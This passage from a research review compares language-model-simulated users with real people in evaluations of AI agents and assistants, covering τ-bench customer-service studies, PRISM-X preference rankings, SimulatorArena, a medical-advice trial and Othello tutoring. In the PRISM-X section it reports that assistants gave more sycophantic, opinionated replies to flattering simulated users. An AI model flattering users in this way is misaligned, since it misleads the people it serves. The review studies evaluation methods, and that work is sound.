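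Sessions with the simulated customer also failed in different ways from sessions with people. The agent took the right action with a wrong detail, such as the wrong item number, in 32.2% of simulated sessions, within the range of 23.2% to 45.8% across the human groups. It took unnecessary actions less often with the simulated customer than with any human group (5.6% against 7.6% to 13.3%), but it more often left out or misstated information the customer needed (31.4% against 12.2% to 23.6%).

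To find out who was responsible, the researchers read 45 failed sessions of each kind, matched on difficulty.

| Source of the failure | Simulated sessions | Human sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The samples of 45 are small, so the 22-point difference in the customer's share has a wide 95% interval, from about 2 to 42 points. The direction of the difference is fairly reliable, but its size is uncertain. Blame also depends on the rules for assigning it. When Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed simulated sessions in 2024, they attributed only four to faulty customer instructions and the other 36 to the agent, including the one in which the customer approved the wrong lamp.

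Still, the difference would affect a developer's priorities. A developer reading transcripts of simulated sessions would see reason to improve the agent's execution, such as making sure it quotes every price the customer asked for. With people, more of the problem came from customers who misunderstood something or carried out only part of their instructions. An agent can help with that too, for example by reading the order back before changing it.

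### The calibration error, worked through

τ-bench has no difficulty ratings, so Seshadri and colleagues made their own. They ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer and counted the successes, which gives six levels: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. They picked three tasks from each level. The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks is therefore 50% by construction. Participants in the United States had a success rate of 45.2%.

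A gap of about 5 points looks harmless, but the calibration error compares the rates level by level:

calibration error = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + … + w₆|h₆ − s₆|

Here *h* is the success rate with people at a given level, *s* is the rate with simulated customers, and *w* is that level's share of the human sessions. The two levels with the largest gaps for the American participants were these:

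| Simulated success rate | Human success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 points |
| 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 points |

Weighting these two levels equally gives an error of (30.8 + 21.0) / 2 = 25.9 points. The two gaps have opposite signs, so the overall averages look close. The calibration error over all six levels is 15.1 points. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make agents look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones.

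Part of that pattern is an artefact of grouping tasks by their success rate over five runs, which is a rough estimate. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time with simulated customers still has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs and being placed in the 0% level. Some tasks in that level therefore failed by chance, and repeating the whole group should give a success rate above zero. Likewise, repeating the tasks that succeeded in all five runs should give a rate below 100%.

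Suppose a simulated customer behaved exactly like people, and the tasks' true success rates ranged evenly from 0 to 100%. A task with *k* successes in five runs would then have an expected true rate of (k + 1)/7:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate used in the comparison | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Expected true rate | 14% | 29% | 43% | 57% | 71% | 86% |

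The last two rows differ by 8.6 points on average, so under this assumption a perfect simulator would show a calibration error of that size, before adding any chance variation in the human sessions. Some tasks may always succeed or always fail, which would make the artefact smaller. But results on τ-bench vary a lot between repeats. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks on an average attempt, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

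Seshadri and colleagues also reran the 18 tasks after telling the simulated customer to be less polite, and 11 moved to a different difficulty level. They interpret this as sensitivity to the prompt. However, if the tasks' true success rates are evenly spread, about 11 would change level even in a rerun with the same prompt.

This kind of noise explains roughly half of the gap at the 0% level (14 of 30.8 points) but only about 3 of the 21 points at the 60% level, where the agent does seem to have done worse with people. But each level has only three tasks, so an unlucky selection could explain some of the remaining gap. A better design would use one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks and a new set to measure the simulated success rate.

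The agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet simulated the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of almost 9 points between the lowest and highest.

### Dialect, age and country

The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Participants reported their own everyday dialect. Participants in the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34.

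| Group | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
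| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent's success rate was 11 percentage points lower with AAVE speakers than with speakers of Standard American English. Noise in the difficulty levels can't explain this gap, because both groups drew their tasks from the same 18 and the comparison doesn't involve the simulated runs. In a regression that controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, speakers of Standard American English still had about 1.8 times the odds of success.

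The cause is unclear. The agent made more mistakes of detail with AAVE speakers (39.0% of sessions against 25.2%) and omitted more required actions (23.0% against 18.5%). These results are consistent with the agent understanding their messages less well, but also with participants reading the instructions differently, since those were in standard English. Seshadri and colleagues do not break down the blame for failures by dialect. Their recruitment also paired dialect with race, so the study cannot separate the effect of how people wrote from other differences between the groups.

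The dialect gap grows with age, reaching almost 19 points among people aged 55 and over. That difference is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because it is based on 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries are not statistically significant.

The calibration errors need more caution than the success rates. A calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between the overall averages. With equal weights, it must be at least 10.6 points for AAVE speakers (50.0 − 39.4) and at least 0.6 for speakers of Standard American English. Most of the difference between their calibration errors (20.3 and 11.7) could therefore follow from the agent's lower success with AAVE speakers, whatever the simulated customer was like. Small groups also increase the error. Forty people doing four tasks each leave about 27 sessions per difficulty level, and a success rate from 27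 sessions is typically off by nearly 10 points. The formula uses absolute differences, so these errors don't cancel. The ranking of India, Kenya and Nigeria could easily change if the study were repeated.

A developer who tests with one simulated customer gets one success rate. Here it was 50%, which was almost exactly right for one group of Americans but more than 10 points too high for another. The developer could not have detected this difference from the simulated sessions.

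### An index of how closely simulated customers resemble people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison at Carnegie Mellon University in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 models in the same role, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate batches of participants each covered every task once, for a total of 495 sessions, which also let the researchers measure a human baseline.

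They scored the customers' messages on four dimensions, mostly by matching words and patterns:

- communication style: length of messages, share of very short ones, politeness, repetition
- information pattern: how much the customer gives away at the start, and how many names, order numbers and similar details each message contains
- clarification: hedging, expressions of certainty, questions, and objections such as "are you sure?"
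- error reaction: frustration, accusations, and switching to another request

For each feature, the Dice score compares the model's average *M* with the human average *H*:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

It is 100 when the averages are equal and falls towards 0 as one outgrows the other. Some of the published averages give these scores:

| Feature | Model | Model's average | People's average | Dice |
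|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of three words or fewer | GPT-4o | 1.0% | 29.0% | 6.7 |
| Polite turns | GPT-4o | 49.0% | 15.3% | 47.6 |
| Identifying details per turn | UserLM-8B | 4.8 | 2.6 | 70.3 |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | GPT-4o | 14.6% | 7.3% | 66.7 |
| Turns that switch strategy | GPT-4o | 19.1% | 8.4% | 61.1 |

The score depends only on the ratio, so a model that does something twice as often as people always gets 66.7, whether the rates are 2% and 1% or 80% and 40%. It also compares only averages, so it does not measure how much customers differ from one another.

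Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that error reaction is the least reliable dimension. Their program searches all the customer's messages, including those that don't follow an error. It counts the word "instead" as a switch of strategy, although customers exchanging a product might use the word simply to say what they want.

The User-Sim Index averages six numbers: the scores for the four dimensions, 100 minus the calibration error in points, and a score for how closely the model's survey ratings match people's. For the best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, it works out as

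(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0

People compared with other people score 92.7.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Calibration error (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 11.1 | 74.7 |
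| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 10.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 19.2 | 46.9 |

Models fall furthest short on style. Newer or more capable models don't reliably simulate customers better. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among OpenAI's GPT models, however, more capable versions tend to score higher. HumanLM-opinion, one of four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human, ranked last of all 31 models.

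However, the index total can hide differences between measures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played the shoppers in the Rufus study, has one of the lowest totals, but its calibration error of 8.1 points equals the human baseline. It predicted the agent's success as well as a second group of people did, even though it sounded very little like them. Claude is therefore a better choice than DeepSeek when only success rates matter, but a worse one for studying how customers phrase requests. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which compares simulated customers with human results on τ²-bench, also finds that the most lifelike simulator isn't always the best predictor of outcomes.

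### Is simulation an easy mode?

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of sessions when people played the customers. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models in that role, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". Simulated customers volunteer the information the agent needs, stay cooperative when it makes mistakes and rarely show frustration.

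In a retail task about returning an air purifier, the human customer responded to a request for identification with a name and postcode, then gave a user number when that failed. Asked later which order it was, the person wrote "I am not sure". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the item, order number and refund method together, and finished in three turns, compared with eight for the person. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the pattern, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

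When the four models with special training played the customer, the agent succeeded less often than it did with human customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor grasp of complicated role-play instructions, not to greater realism. Human participants who can't follow the instructions may also lower the success rate. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the customer was responsible for most of the failed human sessions.

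One τ-bench task shows how this could happen. The customer has $1,131 of credit left for an order of more than $1,160. They should ask to split the payment. If that is impossible, they should ask which item is most expensive and try to cancel it alone, then try switching everything to the cheapest versions, and finally cancel the whole order. A language model has these instructions in its context for every message, while a participant has to keep checking a side panel to work out which step comes next. Participants may therefore misread what the customer wants, a mistake real customers rarely make about themselves, even when they are vague or impatient.

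The 14-point gap between 63.6% and 77.8% arises partly because real people are harder to serve and partly because participants are imperfect actors. Zhou and colleagues probably reduced the bad acting by keeping only sessions that passed a quality check by GPT-5. The check was strict, and in a trial on 51 sessions it rejected 15, including six that a researcher had judged acceptable. It may also have removed some natural carelessness that a real agent has to cope with. The 77.8% figure is probably somewhat high by luck, because it is the highest of 31 results.

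### Ratings and rewards

After each session, Zhou and colleagues' participants said whether the agent had completed the task and rated it on qualities such as efficiency, smoothness and whether they would use it again. Models then rated the same sessions, which tests them as evaluators separately from their role as simulated customers.

GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average, gave much higher ratings than people did for how the session felt. Its ratings were 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for whether the agent seemed human, which is more than half the length of the scale, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. But its ratings for whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's, by 0.15 points. Because the errors run in opposite directions, subtracting the same constant from every answer would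 not fix them.

The test's interface may explain some of the difference in how human the agent seemed. It showed participants the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool use, and some complained that this made the replies look long-winded.

The comparison also casts doubt on the automatic reward. People judged 70.6% of sessions with a reward of 0 to be successful, compared with about 67% of sessions with a reward of 1 (the other 33% were judged unsuccessful or only partly successful). The overall success rates are close, at about 68% according to people and 64% according to the reward, but the two measures agree on individual sessions only about as often as expected by chance.

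Correct refusals account for part of this. Participants could answer that the task had failed because of a policy that the agent clearly explained. Of the sessions with that answer, 81% earned the reward, because the agent was right to refuse what the customer wanted.

Zhou and colleagues rightly conclude that the reward misses what people care about, but participants are also in a poor position to judge whether a task succeeded. They can't see the database, so if the agent reports a successful exchange, they will call the task complete even if the wrong lamp is on its way. A real customer would find out when the parcel arrived. Later audits also found faulty tasks and scoring in the benchmark.

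A third test with people shows the same mismatch. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports 239 chats between 36 participants and two versions of an agent on τ²-bench tasks. The automatic success rates were 29.5% and 36.4%, while participants considered the task complete in 56.0% and 62.6% of chats. The same version scored higher on both measures, so the automatic success rate may still help to compare agents even if it is a poor guide to individual sessions.

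### Planning conversations outside customer service

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found an even larger difference in style when users had no fixed outcome to reach. They collected 2,124 conversations in which 146 people asked an AI assistant for help with trip planning, recipes, gifts or learning a skill, and 1,856 in which a GPT model played the user.

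| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 3.82 | 4.44 |
| Tokens (word fragments) per user turn | 178 | 37 |
| Conversations in a polite tone | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Conversations with purely positive feedback | 99.6% | 25.1% |
| Conversations in which the user promises to follow the advice | 95.6% | 13.6% |

The number of turns was again the closest match. Simulated users gave the assistant almost perfect marks for satisfaction, averaging 1.997 out of 2 for both detail and practical usefulness, while human users averaged 1.65 and 1.57 for their own conversations. Outside human raters gave the simulated conversations 1.87 and 1.82, which was lower than the simulated users' marks but higher than the human users'.

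Simulated users always talked to a GPT model, while people talked to one of several assistants, including Claude and Gemini. Wang and colleagues found that the main differences between people and simulated users held whether or not the person's assistant was a GPT model.

### Where the two τ-bench studies disagree

Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote about as many words per turn as people, while Zhou and colleagues gave the same model one of its lowest scores for style. Both can be right, because an average of 13 words can come from messages that all have about 13 words or from a mixture of "yes", "wrong reservation" and long explanations. Zhou and colleagues' participants wrote very short messages 29 times as often as GPT-4o did. An agent has to work out what a two-word reply refers to, and the average length doesn't show how often that happens.

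Even the average word count doesn't match for every model. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reuses Zhou and colleagues' human conversations and reports 9.2 words per turn for people against 54.6 for a default simulated customer. None of its simulated customers ran on GPT-4o. The close match on words in Seshadri and colleagues' study comes from one model with one prompt, so a team that switches models would have to check it again.

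The studies also differ on calibration. With GPT-4o as the customer, Seshadri and colleagues report an error of 15.1 points relative to American participants, and Zhou and colleagues report 9.6. The studies used different agents and tasks, and the difference in method probably matters too. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by the agent's average success with all 31 simulated customers, which is far steadier than the average of five runs with one customer that Seshadri and colleagues used. They also measured a human baseline of 8.1 points, so GPT-4o's error is only 1.5 points above what a second group of people would produce. Seshadri and colleagues have no such baseline, so their 15.1 points can't all be attributed to the simulator.

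The two studies otherwise agree. In both, GPT-4o was two to three times as polite as people, and the agent's overall success rate was higher when GPT-4o or most other models played the customer than when people did. Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent's success rate with human customers depends on who those customers are. Two-thirds of Zhou and colleagues' participants were White and 89% spoke English as their main language, so their 63.6% may overstate the agent's success rate with other customers.

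Neither study tested how well simulated customers help developers choose between agents, which may be the use developers care about most, because each study paired people with a single agent. A bias that affects every agent equally would not change the choice, but a simulated customer that gives all its details at once could favour an agent that is bad at asking questions. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) examines this with 351 sessions from real users. Of the six simulators it compared, the one whose ranking of agents was closest to people's was not the one that best reproduced the users' behaviour, so a team that picks the most realistic simulated customer may be picking the wrong one for comparing agents.

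## Experiments with AI assistants repeated with simulated participants

The τ-bench studies left open whether simulated users would prefer the same assistant as people when several are compared. Four other research teams each ran an experiment with people and then repeated it with simulated participants. Where the assistants differed clearly, the simulated results would have led to much the same conclusion about which ones people prefer. But they would have been misleading about what a particular person prefers and, in a medical experiment, about whether an assistant helps people at all.

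### Four models compared twice

The largest comparison of preferences comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated chatbot replies for an earlier dataset called PRISM. Two years later the researchers brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- Base: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as released
- Pooled: the same model after further training on the preferences of all PRISM participants
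- Personal: similar training, plus a short learned code that stands for the individual participant
- Prompted: a Llama model with a written description of the participant in its instructions and no extra training

Each participant did four rounds: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening message, read four replies side by side, chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, and then ranked the conversations and rated each from 0 to 100.

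GPT-4o then played a digital twin of each participant, based on a profile containing the person's demographics, their description of their own values, and their statement of how an AI should behave. In one condition, the twin read and ranked the four conversations the real person had held, which tests the evaluator role alone. In the other, the twin received only the instructions for the round, held its own conversations with all four models, and ranked those. This tests both roles together and is closer to what a developer would do before recruiting anyone.

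### The group ranking

To turn thousands of rankings into one, Kirk and colleagues fitted a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each system a worth *λ*. The worths add up to 1, and each one is the probability that a participant ranks that system first. In a comparison of two systems:

probability that *i* beats *j* = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

People's rankings gave worths of 0.31 for Personal, 0.30 for Pooled, 0.22 for Base and 0.17 for Prompted. Personal therefore beats Prompted 65% of the time, but Pooled only 51% of the time.

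The twins' worths correlated with people's at 0.99 when the twins judged transcripts and 0.98 when they held new conversations. A high correlation is easy to get with only four systems, so the errors are more informative. The root-mean-square error was 0.010 for transcripts and 0.012 for new conversations. Twins with no preferences would have given every system a worth of 0.25, for an error of about 0.058. So the twins reproduced the strength of people's preferences as well as their order.

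The twins that judged transcripts put Pooled ahead of Personal. This is hardly a mistake, since the human participants' top choices showed no significant difference between the two models.

Reply length explains part of the agreement. People tended to prefer the models that wrote more, and the twins showed this bias to about the same degree. First replies averaged 355 characters for the two models with extra training, 306 for Base and 262 for Prompted, so ranking the models by length alone would have given almost the same order. The twins also favored specific answers and flattery about as much as people did. GPT-4o's choices evidently reflect many of people's average preferences, but this experiment can't show whether they would still match people's choices if the better model wrote shorter answers.

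### A correct ranking from wrong individual answers

Suppose ten people each name their favourite of three assistants, and a digital twin of each person does the same. The answers are invented.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's favourite | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | C | C |
| Twin's favourite | A | A | A | B | C | B | A | C | A | B |

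Both rows contain five votes for A, three for B and two for C, so the twins get the ranking right. But only four of them agree with the person they model. Randomly shuffling the people's own answers would give about as many matches, with an average of 10 × (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 3.8. Predicting A for everyone would give five matches, but it wouldn't rank B and C.

PRISM-X shows the same pattern. Kirk and colleagues measured individual agreement with Kendall's τ (unrelated to the benchmark's name), which compares two rankings pair by pair:

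τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four systems make six pairs, so a twin that orders five pairs the same way as the participant it simulates and reverses one scores (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The table's rows for another participant and for a fixed ranking are estimates from the published worths and pairwise results. The other rows are measured values.

| Prediction of a person's ranking | Favourite correct | Average τ |
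|---|---|---|
| Another participant, picked at random | about 26% | about 0.04 |
| The group's ranking, used for everybody | about 31% | about 0.18 |
| Twin holding new conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Twin judging the person's transcripts | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Twins did better than a random other participant, so they captured something about the person or the round. But twins that held their own conversations named the favourite only about as often as the fixed ranking did, and they did worse on the full order. Their combined ranking matched people's, so a developer predicting individual tastes would have done better to average the twins' answers and use the result for everyone than to ask each twin about its own person. Twins that read the real transcripts did better, but only slightly better than the fixed ranking.

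Kirk and colleagues calculated the human baseline in the last row by turning each participant's ratings into a ranking and comparing it with the ranking the participant had given moments earlier for the same conversations. This baseline is a reasonable ceiling for a twin that judges those conversations, but it is too high for a twin that holds new ones, because a person who started again with four new conversations would probably change their mind more often.

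Low individual accuracy is a serious problem for products that adapt to their users, because developers in personalisation research often use simulated users to test whether a model pleases the specific person it has adapted to.

### The order in which answers appear

The position in which each model appeared was one source of error in the twins' rankings. The researchers shuffled the positions in every round, so each position should have received about 25% of the first-place rankings.

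| Position of the model | People | Twins judging transcripts | Twins holding new conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

People slightly favoured the last panel on the screen. The simulated twins strongly favoured whichever conversation came first in the text they read. After holding their own conversations, they ranked the first one in the text best six times as often as the last one.

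Shuffling cancelled out this bias in the group ranking, but the bias remained in every individual ranking and probably explains part of the twins' low accuracy there. Without shuffling, it would have determined the result. If a team always listed its new version first, that version could rank first 45% of the time even if all four models were identical. By comparison, only about 31% of people ranked the best model in the experiment first. Kirk and colleagues recommend randomising the order. A team could also have each twin rank the same conversations in several orders and average the results, which would require a few more model calls.

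### Different topics and more similar users

Given the same instructions, people and their twins talked about different things. Twins tended to choose long-running policy debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only people brought up abortion, immigration to the UK, or Israel and Palestine. Kirk and colleagues attribute this difference to safety training that makes models avoid starting such conversations. People also discussed news too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data.

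The twins' conversations were also much more alike than people's. The researchers converted the messages into vectors and measured the distance between every pair of users within a round. They compared the distances for people and twins with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It was above 0.90 in all four rounds, so each round had a distance that more than 90% of the twin pairs fell below but fewer than 10% of the human pairs did. The gap was widest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most. A test with 500 twins therefore covers far fewer situations than one with 500 people, especially in emotional wellbeing, where a bad answer could do the most harm.

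A language model scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. People's messages averaged 7.28 for naturalness and twins' messages 2.27. Twins flattered the assistant more (3.41 against 1.18) and more often recited details from their own profiles (3.62 against 1.36).

These habits probably helped change how the four models behaved. Their answers to twins were more opinionated than their answers to people (by 1.25 points on the same kind of scale), more specific (by 0.85) and more sycophantic (by 0.41). A more flattering message from the user tended to precede a more flattering reply with people, but a less flattering one with twins. Both effects are small and come from regressions on conversations that nobody manipulated. Still, a developer checking whether flattery escalates over a conversation would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two runs.

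Kirk and colleagues made their twins by giving GPT-4o a profile, a method they describe as widely used but fairly naive. Better profiles might close some of the gap.

### What a detailed profile adds

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, tested how much detail in a profile helps. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers asked one of nine assistants for tutoring on a maths problem or help writing an email, blog post or creative piece. The workers rated each interaction from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in new conversations on the same tasks, and a separate GPT-4o rater scored the assistant.

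When GPT-4o simulated the user, was given only the task and reasoned before each message, tutoring sessions had about as many turns as they did with people (7.3 against 7.8), but its messages averaged 90 words against people's 16. Adding a profile of the person's habits, such as how thoroughly they answer and how often they ask for clarification, cut the average to 24 words. This profile worked best for tutoring, while the best one for documents also included the person's writing style and their preferences for the text.

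The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It depends heavily on what they ranked:

| What is ranked | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, best profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups (assistant and difficulty or document type) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
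| The nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the middle row, where profiles help most. Agreement on single conversations stays low with or without a profile, so the simulated ratings are poor predictors of how one person's session went. Even when two workers used the same assistant to write on the same topic, their ratings differed by more than one point in 42% of cases.

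A developer choosing an assistant needs the last row. There the simplest simulated user did very well at ranking the tutors, and the profile didn't improve on it. With *n* systems and no ties, where *d* is the difference between a system's places in the two rankings, Spearman's correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

For nine assistants, a rank correlation of 0.97 means that the squared differences in rank add up to 4, as they would if two pairs of neighbours had swapped places. With the profile, they add up to 14. That ranking is still good, and with only nine assistants the gap between the two results could easily be due to chance.

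The simulated ranking of writing assistants matches the human ranking less closely, but people rated seven of the nine assistants almost the same, with averages between 8.45 and 8.82. Another group of people might well have ranked those seven in a different order. Pearson's correlation, which compares scores instead of ranks, is 0.93 when the simulation uses the profile, largely because the simulated ratings also put the one clearly bad assistant, Phi-3 medium, far below the rest. As in PRISM-X, simulation detected only the large differences.

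That limits what Dou and colleagues can conclude from their final test, in which simulated users compared 18 newer and older assistants. Seventeen of the 18 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for interaction quality in writing. The comparison with people gives no evidence that the order within this narrow range is meaningful.

*SimulatorArena* also separates the simulated user's two jobs, writing messages and rating the conversation. When the GPT-4o rater scored the real workers' conversations, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing, over the 27 groups. With simulated conversations and the best profiles, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70. Simulating the user's messages therefore added little to the rater's own errors in tutoring, but more in writing.

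Simulated users with the profile that worked best for tutoring were no harder to tell apart from people than those with no profile, so sounding more human does not explain why that profile worked best.

The gains from profiles would probably be smaller for a new product because, as in the Rufus study, the researchers drew each profile from the same conversation that the simulated user then had to reproduce.

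### Whether the assistant helps

Simulation did worst in a study of whether chatbots help people make medical decisions.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess as if they were at home. Doctors helped write the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

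GPT-4o then played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to act as someone without medical knowledge and consult one of the same three assistants.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

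The main finding was that people who used the chatbots chose the right level of care about as often as the control group and were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so its success rate was at most about 48%. A developer who compared that rate with the simulated patients' 60.7% would have concluded that chatbots work better than a web search, although real users did worse with the chatbots.

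Simulated patients also did not reliably show which scenarios people would find difficult. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none. Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting people's success rate from the simulated patients' success rate. A slope of 1 would mean that when the simulated rate rises by 10 points, the human rate also rises by 10 points.

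| Assistant | Slope, level of care | Slope, relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Simulated success did not predict human success for relevant conditions, and predicted it only weakly for the level of care, where the slope was 0.33. Since most simulated results were 0% or 100%, this slope means that people did roughly 33 points better in scenarios that simulated patients always got right than in those they always got wrong. Even a perfect ordering of the scenarios could produce a slope below 1, because people's results were less extreme. Each line is fitted to only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are wide.

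The transcripts suggest why people did worse. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left out important information in their first message, and only seven of those added more symptoms later. People also didn't always pick the right suggestion out of the assistant's reply. The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all the conversations, about twice as often as participants named one in their final answers. A simulated patient has access to the full scenario and, whatever its instructions, to the medical knowledge of GPT-4o, which named a relevant condition in 94.7% of attempts when it worked alone.

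The participants were healthy people acting out a description, as in the τ-bench studies, so a worried patient might notice and report more or less than they did. Bean and colleagues added the simulation after registering their plan for the human experiment, and the models date from 2024. Newer assistants may ask better questions, but a test with simulated patients who volunteer everything would not show whether they do.

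The mismatch was milder in maths tutoring. Dou and colleagues checked whether simulated students reached the correct answer when the real ones did. They averaged the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a simulated student couldn't score well by always succeeding, which was possible in the Rufus study. The average was 0.61 without a profile and 0.67 with the best one. People were also hard to predict. In 12 of 34 pairs of workers who had the same tutor and problem, one got the right answer and the other didn't.

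### Conversations about Othello

An assistant can also help someone with a task without teaching them anything. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, using end-game puzzles from the board game Othello. In their main group, 111 people worked on one puzzle with a chat assistant that had secretly been given the best move, and then on two similar puzzles alone. Those who thought aloud to the assistant more often did better alone (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked for the solution more often did worse (−0.22).

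The assistant's replies may explain this. It usually gave people the move when they asked for a solution, but was more likely to respond with a hint or a question when they explained their thinking.

To get more conversations to analyse, the researchers had several language models simulate 270 sessions under varied personas. They gave the models 14 real messages as examples, which raised the similarity in style between simulated and human messages from 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. The table shows how each kind of message changed the odds of a particular reply. Values above 1 mean the reply became more likely.

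| User's message | Assistant's reply | People | Simulated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the solution | Gives the best move | 12.95 | 6.07 |
| Asks about a past move | Describes the board | 3.13 | 6.94 |
| Thinks aloud | Gives the best move | 0.44 | 2.22 |

The first two patterns also appeared with simulated players, but the third reversed. Thinking aloud made the assistant less likely to give people the answer but more likely to give it to simulated players, even though their messages closely matched people's in style. A designer with only the simulated sessions would have had no reason to think that encouraging users to explain their thinking leads to more coaching.

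Li and colleagues point to the simulated players' messages, which more often named specific squares and more often did several things at once. When people thought aloud by naming a square and asking for a verdict ("thinking c8, is that any good?"), the assistant often gave them the best move too. Part of the reversal may also be statistical. The human figures for solution requests and thinking aloud are adjusted for what else the same message does, while the simulated ones appear not to be. Without that adjustment, if a message both explained a plan and asked for the next move, an answer produced by the request would also be attributed to thinking aloud.

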